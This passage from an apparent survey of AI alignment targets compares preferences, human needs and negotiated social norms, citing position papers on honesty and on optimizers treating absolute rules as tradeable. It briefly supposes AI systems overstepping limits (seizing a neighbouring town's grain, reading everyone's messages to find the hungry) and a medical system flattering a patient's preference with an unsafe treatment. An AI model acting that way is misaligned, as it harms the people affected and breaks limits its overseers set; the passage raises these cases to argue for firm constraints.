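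*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, goes further and argues that even coherent preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. It proposes that AI systems should, at a minimum, be accurate, honest and competent, even when people would prefer flattery or reassurance. This minimum applies to how a system behaves, while a minimum based on needs applies to what people have. An honest assistant could tell a hungry man exactly which benefits he has lost without helping him get food.

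Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose another alternative to preferences, which is to align each system with norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A tax assistant could then follow the norms of a good accountant without anyone agreeing on a theory of human need. Norms also govern the means a system uses. The capped objective does not rule out taking a neighboring town's grain or reading everyone's messages to find out who is hungry, but people could agree on norms that forbid both.

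The best reply from defenders of needs is that agreements reflect bargaining power. A hungry tenant might agree to let a system watch her home all day in return for meals because she needs the food. Other people, such as future generations, cannot take part in the agreement at all. Under Doyal and Gough's rule that basic needs are not open to compromise, the tenant should get her meals whether or not she accepts the cameras. Needs would then limit what people can bargain away but leave them free to set the system's other goals.

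Such a limit has to hold even when breaking it would please someone. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimization treat rules that should be absolute as weights to trade against other goals. Its example is a medical system that recommends a treatment because the patient prefers it, even though it is unsafe for that patient. If this is right, the problem affects negotiated norms as much as a floor of needs, since a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh either. Engineers can keep some limits outside the optimization, for example with a separate program that blocks the release of penicillin to anyone whose record shows an allergy to it. Such a program can work without representing the reason for the rule, but it protects patients only from dangers that someone has recorded.
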